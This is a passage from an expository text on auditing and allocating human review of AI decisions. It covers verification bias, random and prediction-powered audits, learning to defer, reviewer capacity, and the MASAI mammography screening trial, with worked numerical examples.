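Selective labels can also mislead someone who forms an opinion of an AI system while supervising it over time. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a decision-maker, such as a doctor deciding on biopsies, who learns the truth about a case only after acting. The doctor updates their opinion of the machine only in those cases, which the researchers call verification bias.

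Suppose, for example, that 10% of patients have the disease and that a biopsy is worthwhile if the probability of disease is at least 10%. The doctor's own judgement is right 80% of the time, for sick and healthy patients alike. The machine is either a better type, right 90% of the time, or a worse type, right 70% of the time. With these numbers, the doctor should follow the machine if it is more likely than not to be the better type, and otherwise follow their own judgement. Suppose the machine is in fact the better type.

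1. The doctor trusts the machine and biopsies only the patients it flags. Out of 1,000 patients, it flags 90 who are sick and 90 who are healthy.
2. Each correct flag multiplies the odds that the machine is the better type by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Each false flag multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or a third. Correct and false flags are equally common, so the doctor's trust falls.
3. The machine also correctly clears 810 healthy patients. Each of these would raise the odds by a factor of 1.3 if the doctor knew about it, but the doctor never biopsies a patient whom the machine has cleared.
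4. Eventually the doctor decides that the machine is probably the worse type and goes back to their own judgement, which leads them to biopsy 80 sick patients and 180 healthy ones. These biopsies check the machine's all-clears as well as its flags. It turns out to be right about 90% of the time, and trust recovers.
5. The doctor starts following the machine again, which brings back the false flags and the unseen all-clears.

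De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if the disease is rare enough. With these accuracies, the flags are, on average, evidence against the better machine whenever fewer than about a third of patients are sick. If the disease is very common, here affecting more than about 65% of patients, the doctor may instead become permanently convinced that a worse machine is the better type. Most of its flags are correct simply because most patients are sick, and nobody sees the patients it misses.

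A doctor can therefore keep overruling a good machine without being prejudiced against machines, as ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* points out. This result depends on the doctor ignoring everything except biopsy results. In this example, the better machine flags 18% of patients and the worse one 34%, so a doctor who knew those rates could tell them apart by counting flags. But real machines don't come in two types with known flag rates, and counting flags would not reveal which patients the machine gets wrong.

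### Random audits

The direct remedy is to check some of the cases that nobody would otherwise check. The screening office can telephone the employers of a random sample of applicants, including those with reassuring scores. Because the sample is random, the clerks' hunches and the software's systematic errors can't distort it. Random checks aren't possible in every setting; a doctor, for example, can't biopsy patients at random.

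How many calls does it need? Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the standard 95% interval for an average, which is the sample average plus or minus 1.96 √(σ²/n). Here n is the number of audited cases and σ² their variance. For an error rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). To estimate the rate to within a margin m, the office therefore needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

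| True error rate | Within 3 points | Within 2 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 203 | 456 | 1,825 |
| 10% | 384 | 864 | 3,457 |
| 20% | 683 | 1,537 | 6,147 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many audits. The total number of applications hardly matters unless the audit covers a large share of them, so an office with a million files needs about as many audits as one with 20,000. If 300 random audits find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%.

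A single error rate for the whole office can hide a bias in one group. To examine a group separately, the office needs a sample from that group of roughly the size in the table. It can audit some files more heavily than others to reach those sizes, as long as it knows each file's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

Suppose the office has 9,000 applications with low scores and audits 2% of them, finding 9 errors in 180. It also has 1,000 with middling scores and audits 20% of those, finding 40 errors in 200. The raw error rate among audited applications is 49 out of 380, or 12.9%. But each audited low-score application represents 50 applications and each middling one represents 5, so the estimated number of errors is 9 × 50 + 40 × 5 = 650, or 6.5% of all applications.

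Weighting each file by the inverse of its chance of selection removes the distortion from unequal sampling, but it can make the estimate unstable. An error in a file that had a 1 in 500 chance of selection counts as 500 errors, so the estimate varies widely depending on whether such a file is selected. Weighting also can't account for files that had no chance of selection.

### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

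An audit like this uses the AI assessments only to choose cases. But the office also has an AI label for every file, and even a biased label carries information. Prediction-powered inference, the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, uses both. It takes the average AI label over many unaudited cases and subtracts the average AI error in a random sample of audited ones:

estimate = (average of f over N unaudited cases) − (average of f − Y over n audited cases),

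where f is the AI label and Y is the truth.

Suppose that the office wants to know what share of applicants are ineligible. The software labels 9% of 10,000 unaudited applications as ineligible. The office then calls the employers of 400 other applicants, chosen at random, and compares the results with the software's labels:

- 28 are ineligible and have the right label
- 20 are ineligible, but the software labels them eligible
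- 4 are eligible, but the software labels them ineligible
- 348 are eligible and have the right label

The average of f − Y is (4 − 20)/400, or −4%. The estimate is therefore 9% + 4% = 13%.

The interval around this estimate depends on the variance of the errors in the audited cases and, much less, on the variance of the labels in the unaudited ones. Here it is plus or minus 2.4 percentage points. Using only the 400 calls would give 12%, plus or minus 3.2 points, and the office would need about 685 calls to narrow that to 2.4 points. Treating the AI labels as correct would give the narrowest interval, 9% plus or minus 0.6 points, but the estimate would be wrong.

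The software's bias appears in both averages and cancels out, so the method needs no assumption about how good the software is, though the audited cases must be a random sample of the same population. The size of the bias doesn't affect the width of the interval, which depends only on how much the errors vary. For example, a few human grades will reveal that a grading program marks every essay exactly 6 points too low. Many more are needed to estimate the average precisely if the program is right on average but off by 6 points in either direction from one essay to the next.

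Poor AI labels can make the basic estimate less precise than one from the human labels alone. The usual fix is to multiply the AI labels by a number λ wherever they appear in the estimate. Setting λ to zero ignores the AI labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and that with a suitable λ its variance is no higher than that of the estimate from human labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human labels are needed when planning a study that uses AI labels this way.

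### Choosing which files to audit

Active statistical inference goes a step further by concentrating the human labels where the AI is likely to be wrong. In the version from Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, each case i has its own probability of an audit, πᵢ. The estimate is the average over all cases of

fᵢ + (Yᵢ − fᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ,

where ξᵢ is 1 if someone audits the case and 0 if not. An unaudited case contributes its AI label. An audited one also contributes a correction, weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in the random audit. The variance of the estimate is

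(1/n) × {Var(Y) + E[(Y − f)² (1/π − 1)]},

where n is now the total number of cases. The second term is large if cases with big errors have a small chance of an audit. Zrnic and Candès show that the best π is proportional to the typical size of the AI error, or more precisely to the square root of its expected square.

Suppose the office has 8,000 straightforward applications, where the software's label is wrong 1% of the time, and 2,000 difficult ones, where it is wrong 25% of the time. The square roots of 0.01 and 0.25 are 0.1 and 0.5, so a difficult application should be five times as likely to get an audit. The table compares ways of allocating 400 audits when 12% of all applicants are ineligible.

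| How the office chooses | Straightforward files audited | Difficult files audited | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for every file | 320 | 80 | ±2.4 |
| In proportion to the true error size | 178 | 222 | ±1.8 |
| In proportion to an overconfident estimate | 30 | 370 | ±3.1 |
| Half overconfident estimate, half equal chance | 175 | 225 | ±1.8 |

If every file had the same chance of being audited, the office would need about 716 audits to match the second row. In the third row, the software estimates that it is wrong on 1 in 10,000 straightforward files, but the real figure is 1 in 100. The office then audits about 30 of these files and each one counts for 270 files, so the margin depends heavily on whether an error turns up among them. The margin is almost as wide as it would be without AI labels.

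The last row mixes the targeted rule with an equal chance for everyone, a precaution that Zrnic and Candès recommend. An even mixture almost fully restores the precision here, though that is partly luck. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, saw the problem in real survey data. When they estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate using a model deliberately trained on little data, targeted sampling did worse than equal chances. Their method estimates how trustworthy the uncertainty scores are and sets the mixture accordingly. It did better than both targeted sampling and equal chances, and in large samples the right mixture is never worse than either.

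Reasonable uncertainty scores can considerably reduce the number of human labels needed. Zrnic and Candès report needing over 80% fewer than ordinary sampling in their best case. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, needed over 25% fewer in each of three studies of text, on politeness, stance and bias. In the chest X-ray example, Ma and Candès learned from data how the chance of an audit should rise with uncertainty, and their labels were as informative as up to nearly three times as many ordinary ones. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, extend the approach to several AI systems with different costs. Wu (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, used earlier results to choose each new case to label. This beat an older sequential method in most tests, but comparisons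 with simpler methods, including giving every case an equal chance of selection, showed that the extra adaptivity sometimes made results worse.

These methods estimate an average, such as the share of ineligible applicants, and aren't meant for choosing which decisions to review. For a yes-or-no outcome, they favour files with scores near 0.5 rather than near the office's threshold. So the office needs two lists of files, one for improving decisions and a partly random one for checking the software.

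### Changing one detail at a time

An auditor can sometimes find bias without knowing the truth about any case, by changing only one detail that shouldn't matter and checking whether the assessment changes. IZA's *Can AI solve the peer review crisis in economics?* (2025) reports on a study that did this with 9,030 versions of 30 economics papers. The AI ratings favoured prestigious institutions, well-known economists and men, even when the content was identical.

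Leysen and colleagues varied only the statement of how a paper's authors had used AI, and had each AI reviewer read every version twice so they could separate bias from noise. In a simulated conference that accepted the best-rated 27.4% of papers, they changed one accepted paper at a time to state that an AI agent had done much of the research. Some papers would have been rejected just because a second reading gave a different rating. Where the statement had a statistically significant effect on ratings, it caused a further 8 to 18% of the accepted papers to be rejected.

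One of the six reviewers, a model called Jev, gives a probability for each possible rating. When the researchers ranked papers by Jev's average rating instead of its most likely rating, the extra rejections rose to 77%. The average separates papers much more finely, so a small penalty can move a paper below many other papers. Less noise in the ratings can therefore increase the effect of a given bias. The study is preliminary and used one wording for each level of AI use.

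*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) uses the same idea to choose which decisions people should review. The method scores a candidate, replaces characteristics such as sex, race and age group with those of a favoured group, and scores the candidate again. The difference between the two scores is the estimated bias in that decision. Barach reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest estimated bias would find 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for reviewing at random or by group membership.

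The harm was simulated, with no job applicants, employers or human reviewers. Barach trained a simple statistical model on census records to predict who earned over $50,000, and treated a positive prediction as advancing to the next stage of hiring. A candidate counted as "harmed" if the model rejected them but would have advanced them with the favoured characteristics. This applied to 0.90% of 14,653 decisions, or about 130 people. Roughly one in ten of the 730 or so decisions in the top 5% of the list involved a harmed candidate.

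The test is also partly circular, because the ranking and the definition of harm come from the same two scores. Anyone with both scores can already see which rejections would flip, and could list all 130 or so people without a ranking. The ranking is a rather poor way to find them. Half are in the top 1% of ranked decisions, but finding four-fifths means going through the top 34%. One likely reason is that the ranking ignores the direction of the bias. About 7% of decisions flipped the other way, and those candidates, who had gained from their characteristics, also take up places on the list.

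The study does support the narrower conclusion that group membership is a poor guide to which individual decisions a biased model got wrong. It also shows that the method, which changes one detail, reveals only the bias that passes through that detail. Reversing every flagged decision raised women's selection rate from 8% to 45% of men's, still well short of the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Education and working hours, which Barach counted as legitimate qualifications, also differ between the sexes.

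### When the human labels are biased

Audits and prediction-powered estimates treat the human label as the truth. If the auditors are too strict with postal applications, the corrected estimate will have the same bias. And if the software learned from those auditors' past decisions, its assessments may match theirs so closely that the audit finds no bias.

Random mistakes by the auditors are also a problem because, as *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* points out, they raise an AI system's measured error without making the system any worse. The paper cites evidence that the labels in standard chest X-ray collections are noisiest for the oldest patients, so a model could look biased against older people when the fault lies in the labels.

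The screening office has this problem if its clerks, who are right 90% of the time, carry out the audit. Of 1,000 applications with a true ineligibility rate of 2%, they flag 18 of the 20 ineligible ones and 98 of the 980 eligible ones. That is 11.6%, nearly six times the true rate. If the office knows the clerks' error rates, it can work backwards:

true rate = (flag rate − 0.10) / 0.80.

This gives the correct 2%, but the result is sensitive to the clerks' error rate. If the clerks wrongly flag 12% of eligible applications instead of 10%, the formula gives 4.5%, and the office will conclude that a perfectly calibrated program is badly biased.

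The office may do better to buy fewer but more accurate labels. To estimate a true rate of about 5% to within 1.5 points, it needs around 850 employer calls or 3,250 clerk reviews. The calls cost 425 in total (0.50 each), and the reviews cost nearly 490 (0.15 each). The reviews also give a reliable estimate only if the office has the clerks' error rates right. A small set of calls can measure those error rates separately for postal and online applications.

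Where no such check exists, having several people label each case reduces noise, but it doesn't reduce any bias they share. Kleinberg and colleagues found that human noise can be substantial. They trained a second model to imitate the judges, and releasing defendants in the order it predicted worked much better than the judges' own decisions. The office can also test its clerks the way Leysen and colleagues tested AI reviewers, by giving different clerks the same file with only the postmark changed.

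Sometimes the label measures the wrong thing. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends recording who created each label and how, and flagging labels that rest on individual discretion or on a proxy, such as the cost of a patient's care used to measure their need for it. The screening office would make this mistake if it measured wrongful rejections by counting successful appeals, because it would treat the rejection of an eligible applicant who never appealed as correct.

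## How should whole cases be shared out when reviewers are scarce?

Suppose the screening office has checked its scores for bias but has fewer clerks than it would like. It must choose which applications the software decides alone and which go to a clerk. The oldest rule for this is the reject option, which Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Under this rule, the software decides an application unless the expected loss from doing so exceeds a fixed penalty for passing it to a clerk. If that penalty is 0.15, the software decides applications with scores below 0.03 or above 0.85 and passes on the rest.

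Those limits are the ones the office would use for a reviewer who is never wrong. Real clerks may struggle with the same cases as the software, because a poor scan or an unusual document is hard for both. Suppose clerks are right only 60% of the time about applications that rest on foreign tax records. At a score of 0.30, the software would reject such an application, with an expected loss of 0.70. If a clerk decides instead, the expected loss is

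0.40 × (0.30 × 5 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.88.

The reject option passes this application to a clerk because 0.70 is far above 0.15, and the decision gets worse as a result. It also ranks this application ahead of an ordinary one with a score of 0.10, although a clerk would reduce the expected loss on the ordinary one from 0.50 to 0.14.

A better rule is for the office to defer a case to the clerk if the gain from doing so, the software's expected loss minus the clerk's, exceeds the cost of the clerk's time. The gain is −0.18 for the foreign tax records and 0.36 for the ordinary application. It can be negative because the clerk's decision is final. If the office could overrule the clerk, the gain would be the expected boundary regret described earlier.

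### Learning to defer

To use this rule, the office has to predict when a clerk will be wrong. In 2018 Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed training the software and the deferral rule together, on past cases that record what the person decided. They called this learning to defer. If all errors count equally, the quantity to minimise is the joint loss

L(h, r) = E[ 1{r(x) = 0} × 1{h(x) ≠ y} + 1{r(x) = 1} × 1{m ≠ y} ].

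Here x is the information the software has about the case, y is the right answer, h(x) is the software's answer and m is the person's. The rule r(x) is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if not, and 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. So the system loses a point whenever whichever of the two decides the case is wrong. The loss is lowest when h gives the most probable answer and r sends the person exactly those cases where the person is more likely than h to be right.

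The joint loss is hard to minimise directly. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss. But this loss counts mistakes, so it changes only when the answer to some case changes. A small step usually changes no answers, so the loss stays the same and training has no direction to follow.

Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute loss, chosen so that minimising it leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag showed in 2020 that the substitute from 2018 lacked this property, and offered one that has it. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The model divides a total share of 1 among all the answers, including "defer", and training minimises

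−log q(y) − 1{m = y} × log q(defer),

where q is the share. The first term falls as the right answer's share grows. The second falls as the share for deferral grows, but it counts only in cases that the person got right.

Suppose an application is eligible with probability 0.7 and a clerk would judge it correctly with probability 0.8. The best shares for "eligible", "ineligible" and "defer" are proportional to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, so they are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44. "Defer" has the largest share, so the application goes to a clerk. If the clerk's probability of being correct were only 0.6, "eligible" would have the largest share and the software would decide.

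An office that wants to rank cases also needs the clerk's accuracy. It can calculate this from the shares (0.44/0.56 ≈ 0.8), but training doesn't prevent the ratio from exceeding 1, so an imperfectly trained model can give an accuracy above 100%. Verma and Nalisnick identified this flaw in 2022 and proposed a different substitute.

Joint training also has a practical drawback. It doesn't penalise the software for mistakes on cases passed to people, so the software can specialise in the others. If half the clerks are ill one day, the software must decide cases it never learned to handle. For this reason, Alves and colleagues instead train one model to predict the outcome and another to predict whether the person will be right, weighting each past case by how serious a mistake on it would be.

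Much of the recent work relaxes assumptions about the experts. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces the number of expert opinions needed for training. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang and Montreuil, 2026) allows the pool of available experts to change and their accuracy to drift. Its system learns only from the decider it consulted in each case.

### The price of a reviewer's time

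Nothing so far limits how many cases go to people. Suppose 1,000 applications arrive in a day with the scores below. As before, each review costs 0.15 and clerks are right 90% of the time.

| AI score | Applications | Value of a review | Reviews if clerks can do 200 | Reviews if clerks can do 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 150 | 0.36 | 50 | 150 |
| 1/6 | 50 | 0.67 | 50 | 50 |
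| 0.30 | 100 | 0.48 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 0.20 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a limit, the office would review 400 applications. If the clerks have time for only 200, the office should rank the applications by the value of a review and review the top 200. No other choice of 200 does better, because swapping a reviewed application for an unreviewed one would never increase the total value. These 200 reviews reduce the day's losses by about 99, compared with about 31 for 200 applications chosen at random.

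The last application reviewed has a value of 0.36, and so would the next one. This is the shadow price of a review, the amount the office would gain from being able to do one more. Overtime is therefore worth buying at up to 0.36 per review, more than twice the usual cost. If clerks can do 350 reviews, the shadow price drops to 0.20. The office can also use the shadow price to decide on each new application, reviewing it only if its value is at least that high. At a shadow price of 0.36, the range of scores worth reviewing narrows from 0.054–0.536 to about 0.10–0.39.

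*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) proves a general version for any number of deciders, whether people or AI systems, each with a fixed share of the work. Each decider *a* has a penalty λₐ, and the best policy gives each case to the decider with the highest expected accuracy after subtracting the penalty. With two deciders, this again means ranking cases by the difference in expected accuracy and giving one decider the top-ranked cases, up to its capacity.

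An organisation rarely knows these accuracies or prices in advance, so Wu and colleagues estimate both as cases arrive. Each case that a decider receives raises that decider's price, and each case that goes elsewhere lowers it. The method made fewer errors than random assignment with the same workloads on every dataset they tried, including one where a human annotator and a neural network shared the labelling of noisy pictures. It did not always beat the better decider working alone, as expected when each must take a fixed share of cases, including some the other would handle better. Having to learn as cases arrived also added errors. When two classifiers split a set of medical images equally, the error rate was about 23%, compared with 16% for a rule fitted with hindsight and without workload limits.

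### Several reviewers with daily limits

When two clerks differ in skill, giving each file to the best available clerk can waste the better clerk's time. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one more file today. Ana's expected loss is 0.10 on the first file and 0.12 on the second, while Ben's is 0.15 and 0.60. If Ana gets the first file because she is slightly better at it, Ben gets the second and the total expected loss is 0.70. Swapping the files reduces it to 0.27. Adding a penalty of 0.20 for using Ana's time leads to this better assignment, because the first file then counts as 0.30 with her and 0.15 with Ben.

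Alves and colleagues assign a whole batch of cases at once. Their software searches for the assignment with the best expected result, given how many of them each person can take. They tested it on applications to open bank accounts, about 1% of which were fraudulent. A first model flagged suspicious applications, and the software divided these among nine simulated fraud analysts and a classifier.

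In one setting, a missed fraud counted as about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. With errors weighted this way, the loss per 100 flagged cases was 3.40 with their method, 3.63 with an older method that sends a case to the next-best analyst when the best one is full, 4.0 with random assignment, and 4.58 with the classifier alone. Over all six settings, they report an average reduction of 8.4%. In one setting, the method did no better than random assignment because its predictions of which analyst would be right were worse than chance. A formula generated the analysts' mistakes, and real analysts' mistakes may be harder to predict.

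A system like this can also be unfair to good analysts. If it sends the hardest cases to the most skilled analyst, that analyst's error rate rises and may make them look worse than their colleagues. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and judging their performance on those. These cases would also provide fresh data on each analyst's skill.

A reviewer's skill may also vary within a day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's accuracy as depending on how much work they have already done, and sets both a minimum and a maximum workload. If a tired screening clerk's accuracy drops from 90% to 80%, a review at a score of 0.10 is worth 0.22 instead of 0.36, and one at 0.50 is worth nothing. Each file the office sends for review in the morning can therefore reduce the value of reviews in the afternoon.

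### Reviewers with a queue

A daily limit only roughly describes a busy office, where cases wait in a queue. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a language model that can answer questions itself or pass them to experts, who work through a queue. They assume that the experts are always right, so their rule is the reject option with a changing cost. The system should defer if the expected loss from the AI answer is greater than the cost of the expert's time plus the extra waiting that one more case causes.

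Their formula for the cost of clearing a queue shows how fast this grows. Suppose a clerk has a one in two chance of finishing a file in any ten-minute period, and each waiting file costs 0.005 per period. If b files are already waiting, another one adds

0.005 × (b + 1) / 0.5 = 0.01 × (b + 1),

and more if new files keep arriving behind it. An application with a score of 0.50, where a review is worth 0.20 and costs 0.15, no longer qualifies once five files are waiting. One with a score of 0.30 still qualifies with 30 waiting.

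The system must also learn how reliable the AI is, but it sees the right answer only for cases it defers, which is the selective-labels problem again. A few lucky early answers can make the AI look reliable, so the system stops deferring and never corrects the estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using an estimate of the AI's accuracy near the bottom of the range that the evidence allows. With little evidence the estimate is low, so the system defers more and learns more, though this effect is weaker when the queue is long. They prove that the extra loss from having to learn the AI's accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, as long as that accuracy is not too close to the point where the best decision changes. In a test on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts cleared each question before the next arrived,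 but a large difference when they were slower.

### One radiologist or two: the MASAI trial

A large Swedish trial, MASAI, tested this kind of allocation in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one supported by AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists made all the decisions about whether to clear or recall a woman.

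Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, later reported the interval cancers, which screening should keep as rare as possible. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one.

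| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

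With the AI procedure, radiologists in the trial did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The trial was mainly designed to test whether the procedure would increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The whole interval is below the 20% limit, so the procedure passed the test, but the interval includes increases, so the trial doesn't establish that the procedure reduces interval cancers.

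The extra detection is also hard to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports only 11 fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years. Many may be harmful cancers caught early, since most were small invasive tumours. Others might never have caused harm, which is a particular concern with in situ cancers, those that have not spread into surrounding tissue. Screening found 68 of these in the AI group and 45 in the other group.

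*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, shows how strongly the score separated the examinations.

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
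| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

Sending second readers to the examinations with a score of 10 allocates them by cancer risk, but the gain from a second reader depends on how many cancers the first one would miss. The counts by score do not separate out the cancers that the second reader caught. Some cancers that screening misses have low scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study, found that the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening detected but only 45.0% of interval cancers. With a newer version, the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%. The upgrade therefore concentrates second readings on cancers that radiologists already tend to find.

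A hospital might also ask whether anyone needs to read the examinations with low scores, from 1 to 7. Lång and colleagues assume a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour. At that rate, radiologists spend roughly 100 hours reading for each cancer found in this group. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what else they could do with the time. But a radiologist may know things that the image doesn't show. Of the 440 women recalled with scores of 1 to 9, 114 were recalled because they had reported symptoms, such as a lump.

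The trial can't show how much of its success came from the allocation, because it also changed what radiologists saw. They saw the risk score for every examination, and the software marked suspicious areas on those scoring 8 to 10. Removing second readings would not by itself find more cancers, so the extra detection probably came from the marks and scores. Lång and colleagues showed the scores deliberately, hoping radiologists would look harder at high-risk examinations and recall fewer women with low-risk ones. All the readings took place at one centre, with one type of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists.

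Lång, who led the trial, told The ASCO Post that studies of later screening rounds and of cost-effectiveness are still needed (*Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*). Lund University reports that several Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

### When people choose what to hand over

In MASAI, a fixed rule decided who read what. Elsewhere, the person often chooses, as when a traveller decides whether to let an AI assistant book a flight. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can base this choice only on the categories they can see. They hand over a whole category, without checking the software's work, if they expect the software to do better across that category than they would.

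This changes which software is best. Suppose half of a traveller's trips are for business and half are personal, and the task is to judge the highest fare worth paying. For business trips the right answer is always $300. For personal trips it is $60 in weeks when fares are low and $140 in weeks when they are high, and the two are equally common. The traveller knows which kind of trip it is but not whether fares are low or high that week. The software has data on fares but can't tell which kind of trip it is assessing.

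- The traveller alone is always right about business trips. For personal trips the best guess is $100, which is wrong by $40.
- Software designed to be as accurate as possible on all trips, as measured by squared error, has to compromise. It answers $180 in low-fare weeks and $220 in high-fare weeks, so it is wrong by $120 or $80. The traveller never uses it.
- Software designed only for personal trips answers $60 and $140. It is wrong by $240 or $160 on business trips, and its average squared error over all trips is twice that of the general version. But the traveller uses it only for personal trips, so every decision is right.

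Greenwood and colleagues prove that the best delegate can outperform the most accurate standalone system by an arbitrarily large amount when working with a person. Finding the best delegate means searching over which categories the software should serve, and the number of combinations grows so fast that no efficient method is likely to exist for the general problem. Efficient methods exist for special cases, for example when the person's information and the software's are independent and the right action is a weighted sum of the two.

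A designer could instead release a version, see where people use it, and retrain it for those cases. This often worked quite well in simulations, though it did not always find the best design. The method would fail with the traveller, who never uses the first version and so gives the designer nothing to learn from.

### Reviews that train people and improve the AI

So far, we have valued a review for what it does for the case at hand and what it reveals about the AI's accuracy. But reviewing also gives the reviewer practice, and a corrected mistake can help improve the AI. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) uses a computed model to work out the consequences of these two effects. Four cases arrive in each of 30 periods. Each case has three stages, such as a technical, a financial and a legal check, and succeeds only if every stage is right, either because the AI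 got it right or because a specialist corrected it. The organisation can review one stage of one case per period, which costs a twelfth of what a successful case is worth.

At the start, the AI is wrong 40% of the time at every stage, and a specialist who reviews a mistake corrects it 40% of the time. The immediate benefit of a review is the chance that the AI is wrong, the specialist corrects it and the other two stages are right:

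0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.058 successful cases.

This is less than the cost of 0.083, so an organisation that considered only the current case would never review anything, and neither its specialists nor its AI would improve. It would complete the equivalent of about 17.3 cases, with later periods counting slightly less.

In Heydari's model, each review has a 25% chance of improving the specialist, and each successful correction has an 80% chance of improving the AI at that stage for all later cases. The best policy then completes 29.2 cases, after a deduction for the reviews. Reviewing a random stage in each period gives 26.3, and the best schedule fixed in advance gives 26.6. The best policy beats the fixed schedule because it responds to what people and AI have learned. If the AI at one stage has just improved, the next review may be more useful at another stage.

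A simple rule captures nearly all of this advantage. Each review goes to the stage where the AI is least accurate, with ties going to the stage with the most capable specialist. Reviews stop once the AI is as good as it can get at every stage, except for a possible last review that is worth doing for its immediate benefit alone. The rule favours weak stages because all three must succeed, and strong specialists because their reviews are more likely to produce a correction the AI can learn from.

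These results assume that the organisation knows how good everyone is and that nobody forgets anything, and both assumptions favour adapting to events. When Heydari removed the AI's ability to learn, adapting had almost no advantage over the fixed schedule. The model also leaves out the possibility that people lose skills when AI takes over their practice cases. MASAI can't settle whether they do, because the same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and any change in their skill would have affected both. They rolled a die before each session to choose which group to read for.

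## Which parts of a case should a person check?

Learning to defer gives a person either a whole case or none of it. But many assessments combine several judgements, and an AI system may be good at some and poor at others. Tan and colleagues work out which of these judgements a person should make when there isn't time for all of them.

Suppose a foundation rates grant proposals from 1 to 10 based on three factors: the soundness of the research plan, the realism of the budget and the experience of the team. An AI scores each factor from 0 to 1, and a reviewer has time to judge only one of the factors. A formula then combines the AI scores with the reviewer's judgement to estimate the rating that a full human review would give.

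The model uses these symbols:

- J is the number of factors, here three.
- A = (A₁, …, A_J) is the list of AI scores, which are always available.
- H = (H₁, …, H_J) is the list of human judgements, which take time to obtain.
- S is the set of factors that a person judges, and H_S is the list of judgements on those factors.
- n is the largest number of factors that a person has time for.
- Y is the rating from a full human review.
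- g is the formula that estimates Y from A and H_S.

The aim is to choose S and g to minimise the expected squared error,

E[(Y − g(A, H_S))²], with at most n factors in S.

This aim involves no decision threshold. Any improvement in the estimate counts, whereas in the screening office a review had value only if it could change the decision. The model therefore suits assessments that produce a score or a ranking. If the foundation cares only about whether to fund a proposal, some of the checks chosen using the model will not affect its decision.

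The choice of S follows in four steps:

1. For any S, the best estimate is the average rating of all cases with the same AI scores and the same human judgements, E[Y | A, H_S].
2. The error that remains is the variation in ratings among cases that look alike, E[Var(Y | A, H_S)].
3. By the law of total variance, Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | A, H_S)] + Var(E[Y | A, H_S]). The total variance of the ratings is the variance within groups of similar-looking cases plus the variance between the groups' averages.
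4. Var(Y) is the same whatever the reviewer checks. Minimising the error therefore means maximising Var(E[Y | A, H_S]), the variance of the estimates.

For example, suppose four proposals have identical AI scores but would get ratings of 4, 4, 8 and 8. Without a check, the best estimate for each is 6, and the squared error is 4. If a person can separate the 4s from the 8s by judging the research plan, the error falls to zero and the variance of the estimates rises from zero to 4.

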